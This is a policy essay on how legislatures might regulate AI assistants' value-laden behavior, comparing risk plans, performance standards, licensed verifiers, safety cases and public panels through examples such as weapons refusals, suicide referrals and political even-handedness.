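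Coglianese and Crum partly anticipate this problem, since they think a regulator should ask whether a firm's goals for its AI match the regulator's own. They compare regulation to a leash and describe three ways a dog can become dangerous: its owner trains it to bite, a well-meaning owner trains it badly, or it refuses to obey. In all three cases, everyone knows how the dog should behave. Coglianese and Crum don't discuss what happens when neighbors disagree about whether the dog should bark at strangers, a disagreement that the owner's firm grip on the leash does not settle.

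They also argue that management duties can force firms to define harms that are hard to specify. This is valuable when the difficulty is technical, such as deciding which phrases signal that a user is in danger. But if a term is vague because legislators couldn't agree on it, a developer that defines it settles a political question.

Management-based rules can still be a reasonable choice. A legislature could state the objective itself and require developers to plan only how to reach it. But when the objective is in dispute, cost alone can't justify leaving the whole plan to the developer.

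### How different the leading developers are

Coglianese and Lazer's second dimension is how much firms differ from one another and over time. The case for management-based AI regulation relies heavily on a different kind of variety, the many uses of a single product. The distinction matters because so few companies train the most capable models. In July 2026, for example, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill focuses on only "the handful of companies" at the frontier.

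These companies probably resemble one another more than food plants do. They generally pretrain large neural networks, post-train them and sell general-purpose assistants. Many have also adopted similar frameworks for catastrophic risk. A regulator, like any user, can ask each company's assistant the same question about abortion. If ten developers each released four models a year and testing each model cost $500,000, the total would be $20 million a year, which large developers could easily afford.

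Rapid change in AI technology is a better reason for flexibility. Post-training methods changed several times between 2022 and 2026, and a rule that prescribed one would soon have been outdated. But a question about abortion stays the same when the training method changes, so technical change is a stronger objection to rules about methods than to rules about answers.

Companies that build products on these models vary much more. They include hospitals, banks, employers and small software firms, and a model that works well for one can fail badly for another. The argument from variety is stronger for them, but many may, like the small gas utilities, have too few specialists to write a good plan. The US pipeline regulator helped its small operators by developing a simple computer program for writing their plans. An AI regulator could do the same, though the program's default settings would influence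 many companies' value choices.

### Public agreement and the harm of one failure

For value-laden behavior, a legislature should also consider how much the public agrees. When almost everyone wants the same result, the legislature gives up little control by letting developers write their own plans, because an inspector can recognize a plan that ignores what the public wants. When people are divided, two opposite plans can both look reasonable, and the inspector has no basis for rejecting either. People need to agree on the tradeoffs as well as the aim. For example, nearly everyone wants chatbots to help prevent suicide, but not everyone wants a chatbot to notify a teenager's parents.

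The harm done by a single failure also matters. The National Academies committee included severity in its list, but it was thinking of accidents such as explosions. Suppose an assistant mishandles one kind of request 1 time in 10,000 and receives a million such requests a year, so it fails 100 times. A hundred slightly lopsided summaries of a tax plan would do little harm, but a single set of working instructions for a biological weapon might kill thousands of people.

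A good average score is not enough for severe dangers, and tests can't prove that a model will never fail. For these dangers, the law needs to require several layers of protection and a continuing search for weaknesses. For behavior that is harmful only when it happens often, it makes sense to regulate the average score.

### Free speech limits on dictating answers

A legislature also needs the legal power to adopt the instrument it prefers. In the United States, the First Amendment limits laws about what assistants say, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that favor one viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. The Court did not decide whether an assistant's answers count as its developer's speech. If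 they do, a state will probably find it hard to require political even-handedness. Courts generally give governments more room to require businesses to provide factual, uncontroversial information, and a crisis hotline number seems to qualify.

A recent ruling from Montana shows how a law about AI and politics can fail. A political action committee mailed voters AI-altered images of candidates holding pride flags. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that a 2025 Montana law prohibits such deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. In September 2026, federal judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment. She objected that it treated equally deceptive media differently depending on whether the message attacked or promoted a candidate, according to Idaho State Journal's *Federal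 judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Her preliminary order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

The case concerned people who used AI to make their own political point, not an assistant's answers. A law requiring equal help for opposing sides might avoid the defect Watters identified, but it would still dictate how a private company's product discusses politics.

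A dispute in Minnesota has produced less guidance. The state banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech, with support from the US Justice Department. On September 4, 2026, the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the free speech question, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

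The government has more freedom as a buyer, but that freedom is also limited. The military wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal court in California held that this violated the company's free speech and due process rights, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The government may appeal, and a related case in Washington could be decided differently. An agency can presumably still decline to buy a slanted assistant, but punishing a vendor for its opinions may be illegal.

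### Federal challenges to state laws

States also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. No court seems to have settled the question.

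Federal pressure may change state laws even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and, for some chatbots, child protection plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill was mostly management-based, so a state can't count on avoiding federal opposition by requiring plans instead of prescribing answers.

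Congress could override state laws more securely. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules on companies that use AI, protecting minors and state purchasing. A state could still dictate how a chatbot responds to a suicidal child, but might not be able to make the model's developer publish a risk plan.

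That version is already out of date. In November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, although she hasn't released its full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which probably improves the new version's chances. The US still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

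### Five behaviors compared

The first table applies the criteria to five behaviors. Its entries are rough judgments, because few AI laws have been in force long enough for anyone to study their effects.

| Behavior | Measuring results | Regulated firms | Public agreement | Harm from one failure | Legal obstacles in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with mass-casualty weapons | Refusals are cheap to test, but rare failures are hard to find | A few leading developers | High | Possibly catastrophic | Probably small for free speech; Congress may limit state risk-plan duties |
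| Responding to a suicidal user | Cheap for a referral, costly for the rest of the conversation | Many, of all sizes | High on the referral, mixed on the rest | Possibly a death | Probably small for a hotline number |
| Political even-handedness | Fairly cheap once someone defines it | A few leading developers, with many products built on their models | Low | Slight, but it adds up | Large |
| Equal treatment in hiring | Fairly cheap with data on applicants | Very many, and varied | High on the principle, low on the measure | A lost job | Federal opposition and limits in other discrimination law |
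| Fostering emotional dependence | Costly and slow | Varied | Mixed for adults, higher for children | Usually slight, but it adds up | Uncertain for adults, probably smaller for children |

The second table compares the instrument that would probably cost developers and regulators the least with the one that would leave legislators the most choice.

| Behavior | Cheapest instrument | Best for legislative authorship | Difference |
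|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with mass-casualty weapons | Risk plan | Dangers and minimum safeguards written into the act | Moderate |
| Responding to a suicidal user | Prescribed referral, with a plan for the rest | Prescribed referral, with the main tradeoffs settled in the act | None on the referral, larger on the rest |
| Political even-handedness | Risk plan or disclosure | Performance standard defined in the act | Large |
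| Equal treatment in hiring | Performance standard | Performance standard with the limit in the act | Small |
| Fostering emotional dependence | Risk plan | Ban on particular features or training goals | Large |

**Weapons.** Developers know their own models best, and ways of misusing a model change quickly, so requiring a risk plan is the least burdensome instrument. Legislators can make more of the decisions themselves by naming the dangers, as California did, and by requiring a minimum safeguard such as filtered training data. Because the public agrees on the aim, legislators give up relatively little say over AI behavior when they leave the details to developers.

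**Suicidal users.** A prescribed referral does well on both cost and authorship, but the rest of the conversation is harder to regulate. If the statute doesn't settle it, a court might have to. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence. In September, the state's attorney general asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. If the judge granted that request, someone other than the legislature would have to decide which guardrails were good enough.

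**Hiring.** The standard theory favors performance standards over risk plans here, because selection rates are fairly easy to measure and employers vary. A legislature could turn the federal 0.8 rule of thumb for selection rates into a binding minimum, which New York City's audit law doesn't set.

The limit would be controversial, partly because people disagree about whether unequal results alone amount to discrimination. Federal law forbids employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex, so a company could not reach 0.8 by adding points to some applicants' scores. A state that set such a limit would probably face federal opposition. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the federal proposal of July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", even though the state had already repealed it.

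**Political even-handedness.** Low cost and legislative control conflict most here. A risk plan costs little but lets developers define even-handedness. A performance standard would let legislators choose whether it means helping each side equally or expressing no opinions, but American courts seem most likely to strike down this kind of rule. A state might have to settle for requiring developers to publish test results, or for setting standards only for the assistants it buys.

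Coglianese and Crum suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would need regulation. Governments regulate how recruiters treat applicants, but an American newspaper columnist is free to favor one party. This comparison suggests leaving an AI's political answers unregulated. They would also ask whether AI adds a new risk. It might, because one assistant can answer millions of people in private, where no rival can reply. A legislature could reasonably give more weight to either point.

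**Emotional dependence.** Dependence develops over months, and obvious proxies such as hours of use measure it poorly. Among people who spend more than three hours a day with a chatbot, some may have given up their friends for it, while others may be housebound and have nobody else to talk to. A limit on hours would treat them all alike. These difficulties favor a risk plan, but a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to plan badly, so the regulator would need to check its work closely.

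Legislators could make more of the decision themselves by banning developers from training companion chatbots to maximize the time users spend with them. Inspectors could check the training records for that goal. But a developer could train on users' ratings instead, and lonely users might give the highest ratings to the replies that make them most dependent. The ban would then reflect the legislature's values but do little to change the chatbot. Until researchers find a measure that tracks dependence more closely, a risk plan is probably the better choice for adults, even though the developer would decide how much dependence is too much.

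## Combined designs that leave more of the choice with legislators

A legislature can use a developer's expertise without letting the developer decide how much harm is acceptable, if it sets the goals publicly and lets private firms choose how to meet them. Four designs attempt this. A regulator can examine and approve each developer's plan. The government can license private verifiers to check whether developers achieve the results it has set. Legislators can set a few required outcomes themselves, leave the rest to developers' plans, and review both on a set schedule. Or the law can require members of the public to help set acceptance criteria.

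| Design | Who sets the end | Who chooses the means | Who checks | Who revises the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Legislature in broad terms, then the regulator | Developer | Regulator | Regulator, plan by plan |
| Licensed verifiers | Government | Developer, under a verifier's rules | Verifier, which the government audits | Government |
| Fixed outcomes with scheduled review | Legislature for the main outcomes, developers for the rest | Developer | Regulator | Legislature, on set dates |
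| Required participation | Public panel, on questions the statute names | Developer | Regulator | A later panel |

### Britain's offshore safety case

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document explaining how it will control major accident hazards, and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. Operators finished introducing the system in November 1995, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996).

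The operator identifies the hazards on its installation and chooses its safeguards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then checks whether the document contains enough information to assess. If it does, specialists examine each topic under a case manager and settle most queries by talking to the operator, as Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* describes. After HSE accepts the document, inspectors spend days on an installation watching the work and questioning staff, and the operator must keep the document up to date.

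British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An offshore operator proposes what that means for its platform, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts or rejects the proposal using its own *Safety cases* guidance, which includes published assessment principles. Parliament therefore chose the aim but left the operator and HSE to settle the details.

The work takes a lot of expert time. Coglianese and his colleagues on the National Academies study put HSE's offshore division at about 125 people for some 320 installations, or one person for every 2.6 installations. The American offshore regulator had about one inspector for every 16 facilities. At the British ratio, a regulator reviewing 40 AI models a year would need only 16 people. That is probably far too few, since the lead drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted 100. Hiring enough experts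 could be difficult, since even the US pipeline regulator struggles to match private salaries.

Cost is less of an obstacle for large developers. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports that moving 320 installations to revised rules cost operators about £43 million, or £134,000 per installation. The regulator's charges added about £8,000 per installation. These figures cover updating existing safety cases, so writing one from scratch would presumably cost more.

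Most of the companies, safety representatives and regulators whom Burger consulted considered the safety case the most effective way to control major hazards. They were in a position to judge, but the review did not compare installations under different systems. Some of them complained that safety cases kept getting longer and harder to use.

The most likely failure is that an operator writes an acceptable plan and doesn't follow it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) describes continuing serious failings in how operators seal off equipment, which are one of the main causes of oil and gas leaks. A vaguely worded statute on contested AI behavior would also let the regulator that approves the plans, rather than the legislature, make the value choice.

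### Licensed verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that government set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. A developer would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator but could choose which. The private regulators would write detailed rules and compete for customers, and government would audit their results and withdraw licenses from those that fell short. These regulators might hire experts and update their rules faster than an agency could. But the design depends on whether government can specify the outcomes it wants and measure them.

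American offshore drilling offers a partial precedent. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the regulator required operators to run safety management programs and audit the programs themselves. Coglianese and his colleagues report that operators tended to adopt standardized programs and showed more interest in the documents than in applying them. The regulator then required outside auditors. It could not accredit them itself, so it assigned accreditation to the Center for Offshore Safety, part of the oil industry's trade association. According to Coglianese and his colleagues, the regulator still had to learn to judge the auditors and their accreditor.

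California enacted two laws on AI verifiers on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", including criteria on expertise and independence. Each applicant proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", and the act sets no result that an AI model must achieve. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but it doesn't have to turn those standards into required outcomes.

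Developers also don't have to hire a verifier. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers still have some incentive to take part, because if someone sues over harm, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given public officials more to decide. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in one version the attorney general would have licensed the verifiers and set minimum requirements for their plans, which had to address listed dangers, including "malign persuasion". Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In a later version, a state commission would have written standards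 for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law has neither the presumption nor the commission.

The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The outcomes they check for come from the statute being audited against, so an audit under SB 53 would still check a developer against thresholds that the developer chose. The auditor must give its report to the company, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

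California has begun to license verifiers without setting the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark's design requires. To measure even-handedness, one verifier could test whether an assistant helps all sides equally, and another could test whether it avoids giving opinions. A developer could then hire whichever verifier would pass its assistant. Legislators will receive yearly summaries of the verifiers' methods, which could help them set outcomes later.

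### Outcomes in the act and a date to revisit them

Legislators could write a few required outcomes into the act and have developers write plans for everything else. A regulator would check the outcomes and the plans, then report the results before a date on which the legislature must reconsider the requirements. For companion chatbots, the act could cap the share of crises that a detector may miss and leave the rest of the conversation to the operator's plan. If reports showed that operators met the cap by flagging harmless messages, legislators could add a limit on false alarms.

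Britain's 2015 offshore regulations required a review within five years, covering what the rules were meant to achieve, whether they had achieved it, and whether less regulation could do the same. The Health and Safety Executive reviewed its own regime and recruited participants with help from trade associations. It found no opportunity to reduce the burden on business and put off the problems it had identified until the next review, five years later, partly because the rules implemented a European directive that Britain couldn't change alone.

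That review shows that a timetable can easily lead to a report without a decision. Its questions were also one-sided, covering whether less regulation would be enough but not whether the aims required more. A legislature that wants to keep control of a value choice should have someone other than the regulator do the review, and should require its own members to vote on the result.

### Public panels

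A statute could require a panel of randomly chosen citizens to settle a specific tradeoff, such as how many unnecessary crisis referrals to accept for each additional warranted one. The panel would hear evidence and vote, and the regulator would have to adopt its answer or publish reasons for refusing. Canada's pipeline regulator used a weaker form of public involvement when it consulted both the public and industry in developing measures of pipeline performance.

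In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tested using public input to train a language model. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an assistant. The researchers trained one small model on the resulting document and another on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The two models had similar political leanings.

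The experiment shows that public input can affect a model, but it tested input on principles, not on an acceptable level of risk. The researchers also favored statements with support across the main opinion groups, which tends to exclude questions that divide people. A panel on political even-handedness would have to vote on those questions directly. The most likely failure is that whoever frames the options largely determines the answer, so legislators should write the question themselves.

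### Political even-handedness from statute to review

Scheduled review can be combined with verifiers and a public panel. Suppose a state passes an act that covers only the assistants its agencies buy, which should reduce the free speech problem:

> 1. An assistant shall help people on opposing sides of a contested political question equally well.
> 2. A question is contested if it is on the state ballot or if at least 25 percent of adults in the state take each side.
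> 3. Refusing either side counts as unequal help, but expressing an opinion does not.
> 4. An assistant fails if a test shows with 95 percent confidence that it helps unequally in more than 5 percent of cases.
> 5. The legislature shall vote on sections 1 to 4 every three years.

In the statute, legislators have chosen equal help over a ban on opinions and have resolved close cases in vendors' favor. Section 2 covers a new referendum as soon as it reaches the ballot, without an amendment. Legislators would still have to decide whether it covers a false belief that a quarter of adults hold.

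**Measure.** The regulator writes the prompts and a grading guide. A panel of 100 randomly chosen residents then grades 200 sample pairs of answers. If the panel's majority disagrees with the guide on more than 20 pairs, the regulator must revise the guide or publish its reasons for keeping it.

**Plan and test.** Each vendor files a plan for what the test will probably miss, such as long conversations and questions in Spanish. The regulator assigns a licensed verifier at random and pays it from a pool of vendors' fees. The verifier runs 1,350 new pairs of requests. Under section 4, an assistant fails only if it helps unequally in 82 or more pairs, about 6 percent, to allow for chance. A vendor whose assistant fails 90 pairs has 60 days to correct it before the state stops paying.

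**Report.** Every year the regulator publishes each assistant's failures, which side received less help, and how often the assistant refused. It also publishes how often each assistant gave an unrequested opinion. The act doesn't limit this, but legislators need the figure to see what they gave up by choosing equal help.

**Legislative review.** Suppose that after three years unequal help has fallen from 12 percent of pairs to 4 percent, but unrequested opinions have risen from 5 percent of answers to 20 percent, because assistants have learned to agree with everyone. Legislators could keep the act, add a limit on opinions or replace the equal-help requirement. If they replaced it, verifiers would run a different test and vendors would have to change the assistants they sell to the state.

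### Capture, leniency and deadlock

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. The British offshore industry helped design the safety case system, and inspectors usually discuss problems with operators before imposing penalties. HSE considers this cooperation essential for learning about hazards, but it could also make an inspector reluctant to reject a plan.

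SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, while the agency consults consumer and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The bill came from an outside group, Fathom, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). None of this proves capture, since outside groups often propose bills. Under the even-handedness act, a captured regulator couldn't replace the equal-help definition, but it could still write an easy test. The resident panel would make that harder, and so would publishing the guide.

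Verifiers might also compete by being lenient. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer unhappy with a strict verifier can hire another one next year. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterward.

Choosing and paying auditors differently can help. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to polluting factories in Gujarat, India, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking would work less well for political answers, because two honest graders can disagree. Random assignment also removes much of the competition that Hadfield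 and Clark wanted, though the regulator could give more work to verifiers whose results rechecks confirm.

The hardest objection to answer is that a legislature may be too slow or divided to revise anything. The act has to specify whether the outcomes expire or continue if the required vote fails or never takes place. Expiry lets opponents end the outcomes by blocking a vote, while continuation can keep an old majority's definition in force after most voters have changed their minds. Continuation seems better for crisis referrals, which have broad support and protect people from serious harm. Expiry is easier to defend for political even-handedness, where it is hard to justify binding people to a definition that lacks current majority support.

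Some legislatures won't agree on an outcome. California's Senate approved the final version of SB 813 by 37 votes to 0, but by then the bill required nothing of developers. Legislators who can't choose between requiring equal help and requiring no opinions could make vendors publish a score for each. Agencies would then decide which standard to use when they buy.
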